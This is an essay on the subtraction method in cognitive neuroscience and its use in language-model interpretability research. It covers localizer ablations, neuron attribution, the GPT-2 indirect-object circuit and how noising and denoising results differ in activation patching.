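Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, explains how this could work. She was replying to the psychologist Max Coltheart, who claimed that no imaging study had yet helped anyone choose between two psychological theories. Roskies concedes that a theory stated only in terms of mental functions predicts nothing about where brain activity will occur. To test it with a scanner, researchers have to add a bridging claim, and hers is that activity in the same structures is evidence for the same functions, while activity in different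 structures is evidence for different functions. For example, researchers had found that remembering words and remembering locations involve different brain areas. With the bridging claim, this finding supports the theory that people use two memory systems rather than one.

Roskies uses "evidence" to mean something that should raise our confidence, not a proof. She supports the bridging claim by pointing out that damage to a small part of the brain can disrupt one ability and spare others. The bridging claim is a much weaker requirement than a true theory of the task, but to require it is to concede that we can learn nothing about the mind from an image alone.

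Van Rooij and Holden dispute all three of Roskies's assumptions. They challenge the one about blood flow by comparing the brain to a city. The vehicles burning the most fuel at a given moment aren't the only ones transporting people, and even a car waiting at a junction is part of the traffic. This is a good reason not to treat the brightest regions in a scan as the only ones involved in a task. But Roskies needs blood flow only as a guide, and fuel consumption does give some information about traffic.

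The word "stable" is more open to challenge. In the naming experiment, a region's response to objects depended on whether people had to name them. Roskies could reply that the region had the same function throughout and was used more when people needed a name. That is possible, but then we can't establish what the function is from any single contrast.

### Whether a wrong task analysis goes unnoticed

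A single subtraction usually assumes what it sets out to show. Further experiments can reveal when that assumption is wrong. For example, activity near the insula fell in the verb task, and Friston and colleagues found an interaction that pure insertion rules out.

According to Case Western Reserve University, Anthony Jack and Benjamin Kubit challenged a widely cited 2007 result, in which Malia Mason and her colleagues used a subtraction to conclude that the brain's default mode network is responsible for mind wandering. Jack and Kubit objected that a region can be more active in one task than in another because the other task suppresses it more. In an invented example, activity is 100 at rest, 98 in an easy task and 94 in a hard one. Subtracting the hard task from the easy one gives +4, although both tasks reduce activity. Researchers need a third condition, in this case rest, to see that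 reduction.

Imaging can also help researchers choose between two explanations if they predict different activity. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, discuss two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people say you should divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but should not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. One explanation is that people follow a rule against using someone as a means. Another is that the thought of pushing someone causes a negative emotion, which blocks the calculation of lives saved.

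In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and his colleagues found more activity in regions associated with negative emotion during dilemmas like the footbridge, and more in regions associated with working memory and control during dilemmas like the switch. Del Pinal and Nathan think this favours the emotional explanation, because if people were applying rules in both cases, they should have used the reasoning regions in both.

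Van Orden and Paap could ask how anyone knew which regions were "emotional". If researchers learned that from earlier subtractions, the argument is still circular, just one step earlier. But Del Pinal and Nathan also cite evidence that doesn't come from brain scans. People were more willing to push after an experimenter had put them in a good mood, and so were patients with certain emotional deficits but normal abstract reasoning. These results could have been different whatever the scans showed.

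The economists Colin Camerer and Alec Smith, with 23 co-signers, make a similar argument in their half of the 2013 exchange. One imaging study found that part of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, responded more to gambles with unknown odds than to those with known odds. The researchers predicted that people with damage there would not care whether they knew the odds, and tests on patients confirmed this.

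Van Rooij and Holden reply that combining methods only gives researchers more contrasts to choose from, and that small details of a task routinely lead to contradictory conclusions. This is a reasonable worry about researchers who pick whichever result fits, but it is a weaker objection to a specific prediction about patients.

Van Rooij and Holden also argue that decades of factorial experiments in Sternberg's style have failed to produce agreement about the boundaries of even one cognitive mechanism. Experimenters keep finding interactions, which is what van Rooij and Holden expect if the mind isn't modular. But if those interactions count against the theory of separate components, it is hard to maintain that the theory is unfalsifiable.

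### Feedback that leaves no interaction

Even when feedback leaves effects additive, it can mislead a researcher. Suppose region X receives input a from hearing a word, region Y receives input b from judging it, and each region also receives half of the other's activity:

x = a + 0.5y

y = b + 0.5x

If a is 6 and b is 0, then x is 8 and y is 4. If people also judge the word, so that b is 3, x becomes 10 and y becomes 8. The subtraction gives +2 in X and +4 in Y. These differences are the same for every value of a, so a factorial experiment that varied the input from hearing would find no interaction. X still appears in the image, although it does no judging.

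This supports part of Van Orden and Paap's case, because a subtraction can pass the test for additivity and still put an operation in the wrong place. The image does correctly show that judging changes activity in both regions. To find out where the judging happens, a researcher could disable one region at a time. Judging still raises Y by 3 when X is disabled, but has no effect on X when Y is disabled. This method works only if disabling one region doesn't change the other's equation.

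### Removing a component

Neuropsychologists have long relied on that condition, which they call subtractivity. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes it as the assumption that brain damage can affect individual components, or the pathways between them, without changing the rest of the system. Pure insertion is the corresponding assumption about adding a process to a task.

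Neuropsychologists' strongest evidence for separate components is usually a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Critics have called this reasoning circular too. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, argue that looking for dissociations presupposes modules. There are no fixed criteria for a "pure" case, so when a patient doesn't fit, researchers can keep looking for a purer one. Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, calls the inference from strong dissociations "circular and solipsistic".

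*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tests the inference from double dissociations to modules on a simple electrical system whose structure is known. After systematically damaging the system's parts, the paper concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules even in a system that has them. This undermines inferring a system's components from its pattern of deficits, but it doesn't show that subtractivity is false.

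The philosopher Mace (2025) is more favourable to subtractive reasoning in experiments that intervene on neural circuits. She considers it better than the other approach she examines, though she notes that researchers often cannot control their interventions precisely and have too many candidate functions to choose from.

### Patient JB

Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, tested subtractivity more directly by scanning a patient, JB. At 24, she had a brain tumour removed, which left damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. At first she had severe difficulty with language. She recovered well, except that she could repeat only two or three spoken items, whereas most adults can repeat about seven digits.

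According to a standard theory, when people remember a phone number while they dial it, a short-term store holds the sounds and silent rehearsal refreshes them. Earlier research had linked the store to the area damaged in JB, and rehearsal to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. If the damage had removed the store and left rehearsal intact, Broca's area should still work normally.

JB watched letters appear on a screen and raised a finger whenever one rhymed with "B". In the control task, she judged whether shapes based on Korean letters looked alike. The researchers took six PET scans during each task and subtracted the shape-task scans from the rhyming-task scans. The largest increase was in Broca's area, as in healthy people, and the damaged area showed no increase. Paulesu and colleagues conclude that "the subtraction logic works", at least for verbal short-term memory.

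The prediction could have failed, because losing input from the damaged area might have left Broca's area inactive, or the right hemisphere might have taken over the task. JB did show some activity in the matching regions on the right. To see whether this reflected reorganisation, the researchers later used fMRI to scan 14 healthy people, with an average age of 60, doing the same tasks. The group showed no significant activity in those regions, but eight individuals did in at least one of them. Activity on the right is therefore not necessarily a result of brain damage, although JB might not have had it without her injury.

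The study is weaker as a defence of subtraction in general. Its evidence about Broca's area comes from subtracting shape matching from rhyming, so it depends on the two tasks being suitably similar. They were about equally difficult for healthy people in an earlier study, who got 98% and 97% correct. JB scored 77% on rhymes and 98% on shapes, so her contrast probably included the extra effort of rhyming. Activity in Broca's area also doesn't prove that the area was working as it usually does.

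Her recovery raises a further problem, because the damage extended well beyond the supposed store, and the researchers presume that other areas took over the language abilities she had lost and regained. So the rest of her brain changed, even if the rehearsal system did not. The result supports subtractivity for one system in one patient, and Paulesu and colleagues say that it may not hold for other kinds of thinking.

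### Unfalsifiable, fallible or in need of outside evidence

The best support for the charge that subtraction is unfalsifiable is a point Page makes in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*. No scan can contradict a theory that two tasks use different functions, because the scanner may have missed the difference. Inferring different functions from different activation isn't safe either. High and low tones activate different parts of the auditory cortex, but few psychologists would conclude that people detect them with two different functions.

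Page is right that no scan can strictly refute such a theory. But a scan can make it less likely, which is all that Roskies's notion of evidence requires. Suppose we consider it equally likely that two tasks use one function or two. Suppose also that scans would show different areas 80% of the time if there are two functions, and 30% of the time if there is only one. Then:

- If the scans show different areas, the probability of two functions rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%.
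- If they don't, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 22%.

Henson (2006), also replying to Coltheart, argues that data rarely if ever unequivocally support any theory. Behavioural experiments have this problem too, so it is not an objection to imaging in particular.

Van Orden and Paap's argument therefore helps to show that subtraction is fallible, but it doesn't establish that subtraction is unfalsifiable. Roskies never denied that subtraction is fallible, and the PET experiments had already demonstrated it.

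The argument is strongest as a case for independent evidence. The result of the calculation depends on the 80% and the 30%. If both were 30%, the probability would stay at 50% whatever the scans showed. Researchers can't get these figures from the subtraction they are trying to interpret, and if they get them from other subtractions that rely on the same task analysis, any mistake in that analysis carries over. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* similarly concludes that researchers trying to locate a mental component in the brain must define it independently of the images, because they need the definition to interpret the images.

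## Brain-imaging contrasts applied to language models

After an fMRI localizer picks out a brain region, researchers usually can't switch that region off to check what it does, but they can switch off parts of a language model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used localizers from neuroscience to select parts of language models and then disabled those parts. This worked well for language but much less well for reasoning. Later work has raised doubts about how the method selects and disables parts.

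### Sentences minus non-words

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by subtracting activity while people read strings of made-up words from activity while they read sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same materials, and their method works like this:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. After each layer, record every number in the residual stream at the last token. Each of these numbers is called a unit. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.
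3. For each unit, calculate how reliably its activation is larger for sentences than for non-words.
4. Rank the units and take the top 1%, or fewer.

The measure in step 3 is Welch's t:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Then t = 0.5 / √(1/240 + 1/240) = 5.5.

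The two conditions differ in several ways at once. Sentences have grammar and meaning, but they also contain familiar words and let the model predict what comes next. Matching the lengths may introduce another confound. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to at most 12 tokens. That covers most of a 12-word sentence but may cover only four or five non-words, because unfamiliar strings are split into several tokens. The last token would then often fall in the middle of a non-word.

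A follow-up test addresses some of this. The researchers recorded the selected units' responses to new sentences in a two-by-two design, with real or made-up content words in grammatical or scrambled order. The units responded most to ordinary sentences, as the brain's language areas do, and less to equations, computer code and random characters. So they aren't just detecting real words or any structured text.

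### Removing the units

The researchers then disabled the selected units in ten models and, as a comparison, separately disabled the same number of randomly chosen units. The table shows the average score on three language benchmarks, in percent.

| Share of units disabled | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

One of the benchmarks, BLiMP, tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, so guessing would score 50%. Disabling 1% of units lowered the model Gemma-2B's score from 81% to 52%. When prompted with "The quick brown fox", models without their language units produced gibberish, while four of the five models shown could still finish the sentence with random units disabled instead.

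This is much stronger evidence than a brain scan gives. It shows that the models needed something in those units to do well on language tasks, but not that the units serve only language, because these benchmarks all test language.

AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. But in an EPFL news article by Peterse (2025), Schrimpf, one of the researchers, suggested that the rest of the model "could probably still work well on everything else", though he added that they hadn't tested this.

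If the paper is right, the effects of removing the reasoning units and the language units interact. Suppose a model scores 80% on a reasoning test when intact, 30% without its reasoning units, and 25% without its language units, whether or not it has its reasoning units. Removing the reasoning units then lowers the score by 50 points when the language units are intact and has no effect when they are removed. Subtractivity would fail, and a low reasoning score after removing the language units would not be evidence of where the model reasons.

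### The outlier objection

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the language-network result may have nothing to do with language. They make two points:

- Scores may fall because setting a unit to zero puts the model in an unnatural state, even if the unit's usual contribution was unimportant.
- Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues think that a method based on activation differences is prone to select these outliers. Models depend on them so heavily that even rounding their values can be disastrous.

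Damage from the ablation itself is a particular concern here, because setting a number in the residual stream to zero deletes everything earlier layers have added to it.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because t doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. If we multiply the example unit's values by 20, its means become 40 and 30 and its standard deviation 20, so t is still 5.5. An outlier, like any other unit, has to differ reliably between sentences and non-words to be selected. But some outliers may well do so, and a few could be enough to cause the damage.

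The random controls don't rule this out. If a model had five such units, a random 1% of units would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. The results contain a hint of this problem. Disabling a random 1% of units lowered the scores of nine models by between half a point and three points, but it lowered Gemma-2B's by more than nine. That figure is an average over three random sets, and it would look the same if one set happened to contain a crucial unit and disabling that set lowered the score by 28 points, while disabling the other two had almost no effect. Disabling Gemma-2B's language units lowered its score by 31 points.

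AlKhamissi and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply. The closest work is a 2025 paper by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, including Tuckute from the original team. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applies the same kind of localizer to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, covering 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models.

To check for outliers, they took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer on two separate halves of this data. A method that selects the same outliers whatever the contrast would have found many of the same units both times. The two sets shared 1.03% of their units, about what would be expected by chance. With the real labels, the overlap was 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. This is good evidence that the localizer responds to the contrast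 it is given, but it doesn't show that the sentences-minus-non-words contrast avoids outliers, since outliers could respond specifically to non-words.

Their ablations leave the other half of the objection open. Setting the selected 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, against 1.7 for random units. When they used an average value instead of zero, the figures were 7.9 and 5.8, so most of the difference disappeared. Even this was a weak test, because the average was a single number calculated over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models it was nearly zero, which makes the two ablations almost the same. Setting each unit to its own average would have been more informative.

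Hanna and colleagues prefer to compare circuits, which they find by estimating how much each connection in the model matters for a task. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the proportion of all the connections in either that appear in both. The median overlap was 11% when one task was about the form of language, such as verb agreement, and the other was about reasoning or facts. It was only slightly higher, 15%, when both tasks were about form, which counts against a single language network. But a circuit for one task about form did better on other tasks about form than on reasoning, so the circuits may share something that this measure of overlap doesn't capture.

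### False beliefs and hard sums

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for reasoning. One subtracts easy arithmetic from hard arithmetic, and the other subtracts stories about an outdated photograph from stories about a person with a false belief. The second is meant to isolate theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for arithmetic, and only four did for theory of mind.

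Some of the models scored close to chance before the ablation, so their scores had little room to fall. On a maths test with four possible answers per question, where guessing scores 25%, one Llama 2 model scored 28% both before and after the ablation. Such a result can't show whether the localizer found the right units.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. The team included two of the original researchers, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, who were therefore testing their own method. The new study covered 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The largest model had 90 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion in the original study.

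The researchers ranked the units by t and set 1% of them to zero. They did this with the top 1%, the bottom 1% and a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times for each model. Then they measured accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | False beliefs in short stories | 231 | 11 language |
| OpenToM | False beliefs in longer stories | 686 | 11 language |
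| FanToM | Beliefs in group conversations | 642 | 11 language |
| MATH | Written maths problems | 4,914 | 11 language |
| MathVista | Maths problems with images | 540 | 5 vision-language |
| MMStar | Reasoning about images | 1,500 | 5 vision-language |

If the localizers work, removing the top units should do the most damage, but it didn't do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units lowered scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

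The evidence from the vision-language models is weaker, because with only five models a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. But the results on the language models are a serious problem for the method, and each needs its own explanation.

### Why the selected units might not matter

The top units' weak results suggest that the contrast tracks activity but not causal role. Subtracting easy sums from hard ones removes whatever both need equally, so a unit essential for all addition would cancel out. Units that respond to three-digit numbers would remain, because the hard sums used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones used numbers from 1 to 20. The stories have a similar confound, since the false-belief stories contain people and the photograph stories don't.

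The theory-of-mind localizer is also very noisy, because it has only ten stories of each kind. The unit that reached t = 5.5 with 240 inputs per condition would reach only 1.1 with ten. The method always selects the top 1% of units, and even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story, those selected would have t values above about 2.6 by chance. Many of the "theory-of-mind units" may therefore have been close to a random selection, which would explain why removing them had no more effect than removing random units.

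The bottom units are less puzzling than they seem. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, but they are the units with the lowest values of t. These invented examples show what that means for the arithmetic contrast:

| Unit | Easy sums | Hard sums | Hard − easy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | +4 | Top |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 0 | Middle |
| Third | 5 | 1 | −4 | Bottom |
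| Fourth | −1 | −5 | −4 | Bottom |

The third unit responds strongly to easy sums, and it might well be necessary for maths. The fourth responds more strongly to hard sums, but its response is negative, and the formula that Jamaa and colleagues give keeps the sign. Units not involved in the difference would be in the middle of the ranking. So the bottom units were not a good control, and their importance on MATH doesn't by itself show that the localizer failed. The ablation may also have done damage of its own, since outliers can have large negative t values as well as large positive ones.

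The arithmetic units' effect on theory of mind has at least three possible explanations. Both kinds of task might use the same operation, such as keeping several facts in mind. The arithmetic contrast used 100 problems of each kind, so it may have selected units that affect performance, while the story contrast selected mostly noise. Or the arithmetic units might include outliers that affect performance on every task.

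To separate these explanations, we would need the full two-by-two table, with both sets of units and both kinds of benchmark. Suppose that removing the arithmetic units lowers theory-of-mind scores by 12 points and removing the theory-of-mind units lowers them by 5. If maths scores also fell by 12 and 5 points, the interaction would be zero, and removing the arithmetic units would simply do more damage on both benchmarks. If maths scores fell by 30 and 5 points instead, the arithmetic units would be partly specialised for maths, even though removing them also lowers theory-of-mind scores. Jamaa and colleagues report the comparison only for the theory-of-mind benchmarks.

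Friston and Henson's objection to fMRI localizers, that a preference measured in one task may not hold in another, also applies to language models. For example, a unit that distinguishes 134 + 152 from 3 + 9 may behave quite differently when the model solves a geometry problem.

### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough repair so far, changing the contrast, the ranking and the ablation. The team includes Fedorenko, who helped to develop the language localizer for people.

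The new contrast is a minimal pair in which both prompts require the same operation but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The model has to make the verb agree in both cases, so the contrast doesn't add agreement to a task that lacked it. This design is closer to Sternberg's approach of varying a factor within one task than to Donders's subtraction.

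The ranking multiplies two quantities for each neuron:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Suppose one neuron's activation is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on the alternative, with a gradient of 0. A second neuron's activation is 3 on the original and 2 on the alternative, with a gradient of 1.5. A localizer based on activity would rank the first neuron higher, but multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient gives scores of 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The score estimates the effect that activation patching would measure, without a separate run for each neuron.

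Finally, the researchers gave the neurons the values they would have on the alternative prompt, instead of setting them to zero. They cite Hanna and colleagues' objection as the reason.

They applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their values during a different task, and measured how far accuracy fell. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

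| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Maths, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This comparison, which Jamaa and colleagues' experiment lacked, showed that the neurons mattered mainly for their own domain. The exception was social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the evidence for separate theory-of-mind units is still weak.

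The first row also bears on Schrimpf's guess. Reasoning was almost unaffected when the language neurons had the wrong values. But the replacement values came from other well-formed prompts, so the models could presumably still read their input. Setting a much larger set of language neurons to zero in one model gave a similar result, though only in a single example. The model's account of an ageing rubber band was physically correct but ungrammatical.

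Damage from the ablation is an unlikely explanation here. In one model, disabling the maths, logic and code neurons by swapping in the alternative values lowered accuracy in the same domain by 33 points, compared with 8 for average values and 6 for zero. With all three methods, accuracy in other domains fell much less. The swap has the largest effect because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so the figures in the table are higher than the loss when the neurons merely stop contributing.

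A harder confound to exclude is that tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the neurons might reflect the topic rather than the reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model that fails the reasoning tasks, and found only the division between language and everything else.

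These checks compare the prompts but not the answers. The answers to arithmetic problems are all numbers, and the method scores neurons at the last position before the answer. A neuron that helps the model write numbers would therefore matter for many tasks in its domain, even if it did no arithmetic. GPT-2 might lack this pattern simply because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair.

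Researchers can also choose units without a contrast, by removing them and observing how the model's output changes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A classifier judges the model's text and guides the search. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, far more often than a method that chose parts of the model using statistics from a text collection. In one case, removing 101 heads turned a fluent telling of Cinderella into broken fragments. The selected heads do affect the output, since the search chose them for that effect. But many kinds of damage could make text ungrammatical, so the search's success isn't evidence that those heads handle grammar in the intact model.

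### Functions that don't line up with units

All these methods rank individual units, neurons or heads, which could itself be a mistake. Suppose a model stores a quantity g for grammar and a quantity m for meaning in two units:

unit 1 = g + m

unit 2 = g − m

A contrast in grammar changes both units, as does a contrast in meaning, and setting either unit to zero damages both functions. The functions are still separate, because half the sum of the units is g (grammar) and half the difference is m (meaning). An experimenter could remove g from both units without changing m.

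Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations. In one type of small network trained on several tasks, disabling combinations of units produced a clear double dissociation between two of the tasks (0.47 on their index), while disabling individual units produced none (0.00). They also found separate combinations for grammar and meaning in language models, but there they measured which sentences ended up close together rather than how well the models performed a task.

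A model could therefore have a separate mechanism for theory of mind even though Jamaa and colleagues did not find theory-of-mind units. Better stories wouldn't reveal that mechanism if the experimenter still ranked units one at a time.

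## Prompt pairs and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

A localizer compares many prompts of one kind with many of another. Researchers studying how a model does one specific task usually compare each prompt with an altered copy. A common prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

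Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this task. The model dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. But Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, call the task one of the most studied in the field and still use it to compare methods for finding circuits.

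GPT-2 small is good at the task. On average, its logit for the right name is 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They attribute most of the work to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do |
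|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass this on to the end of the prompt, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
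| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to produce the name when the name movers are missing |

The S stands for the subject, John. Some evidence for these descriptions doesn't depend on comparing prompts. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

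### An experiment where the effects nearly added

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John in two ways, by passing on the name itself or by passing on the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these with a factorial design. They replaced the heads' output with output from other sentences, in which the name, the position or both pointed to the wrong person. The table shows the logit difference in four of their six conditions:

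| | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the name is correct and by 4.93 when the name is reversed. The interaction is therefore 0.39, less than a tenth of either effect. An experimenter who ran either row alone would have reached nearly the same conclusion about position.

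This is close to what Sternberg recommended, because the model does the same task in every condition and only the information passing through one group of heads changes. Other parts of the same circuit are much less additive.

### The backup heads

Most of the groups contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues wanted to check that they hadn't missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the ablation, excluding heads that already belonged to another group, and called them backup name movers.

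If Wang and colleagues had relied only on this ablation, they would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the general problem. Researchers usually test whether a component causes a result by changing the component and seeing whether the result changes. If two components are each enough to produce the result, changing only one of them makes no difference, so the test misses both.

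Wang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

### Two ways to corrupt the prompt

Ablation and patching both need replacement values, and those usually come from a corrupted prompt. Here are two possibilities:

| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
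|---|---|---|
| Clean | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Three names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | None |
| Names swapped | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |

Both corrupted prompts have the same grammar, length and name positions as the original, and all three should be followed by a name. A head that only detects that a name should come next does the same thing on all three prompts, so patching won't reveal it.

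The three-name prompt changes which names occur and removes the repetition. Wang and colleagues chose it because a head that detects repeated names would not show up in the comparison if every prompt repeated a name. The swapped prompt changes only which name plays which role. It keeps the same two names and again repeats whichever comes second.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a longer list of corruptions for this task and identify the property each one traces. They warn that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. By the usual standards of experimental design, the swapped prompt is the better control because it differs from the clean prompt in fewer ways.

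### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analysed what patching measures when components affect one another. Take one head and treat everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it as "the rest". The head's output can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and so can the rest, which gives four possible runs:

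| | Head's corrupted output | Head's clean output |
|---|---|---|
| Rest on corrupted prompt | Y00: corrupted run | Y10: denoised run |
| Rest on clean prompt | Y01: noised run | Y11: clean run |

The table has the same layout as the one for posting a letter with and without a suitcase, with the head's clean output as the letter and the rest of the clean run as the suitcase. Denoising compares the two runs in the top row, and noising compares the two in the bottom row:

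denoising effect = Y10 − Y00 = PIE

noising effect = Y11 − Y01 = NIE

INT = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

Adding the first and third lines gives Y11 − Y01, so

NIE = PIE + INT.

PIE stands for pure indirect effect and NIE for natural indirect effect. Both are called "indirect" because they measure the prompt's effect on the answer through the head. INT is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. If pure insertion held, inserting the head's clean output would have the same effect whatever the rest of the model was doing, so INT would be zero and the two methods would give the same result. INT therefore measures how far pure insertion fails, at least on the scale of logit differences. As with reaction times, an INT of zero wouldn't prove that pure insertion holds.

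Researchers can fill in this table much more easily for a model than for a person, because they can insert any head's output into any run. Completing the table requires two ordinary runs and two patched ones.

Names such as "natural indirect effect" (NIE) come from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how a cause produces its effect, and authors don't use them consistently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that denoising measures, but the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the quantity that noising measures. James Robins and Sander Greenland had earlier called these the pure and total indirect effects, respectively. Readers can tell which quantity a paper means by "NIE" from its formula.

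### The head that matters most and hardly matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated these quantities for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of clean and three-name prompts. The most striking case is L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), a name mover with a PIE of 2.575, an INT of −2.281 and an NIE of 0.294.

To see what this means, suppose that the logit difference is 3.56 in the clean run and zero in the corrupted run. Zero is a reasonable guess, because the three-name prompt mentions neither Mary nor John. The four runs would then look like this:

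| | L9H9 corrupted | L9H9 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest corrupted | 0 | 2.58 |
| Rest clean | 3.27 | 3.56 |

A researcher using denoising would report that L9H9 alone supplies 72% of the model's preference for Mary, while one using noising would report that the model loses only 8% of its preference without it. Both would be correct, because the importance of L9H9 depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

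Other heads differ even more. The table ranks all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
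| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H6 is the second most helpful head when measured by denoising but the third most harmful when measured by noising. This change of sign is a crossover interaction, which no order-preserving change of scale can remove. L9H9's interaction, by contrast, could in principle come from the scale, for instance if an already large logit difference were harder to raise.

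Across all heads, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.509, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, it was only 0.15. These comparisons use averages across prompts, but for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its average.

The backup heads account for only part of the compensation behind L9H9's small NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured how much each other head's NIE rose. The rises for the eight backup heads add up to about 1.06, while the NIE of the negative name mover L10H7 alone rose by 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the compensation therefore comes from a head that normally lowers the score for "Mary" and stops doing so when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues had also noticed this change.

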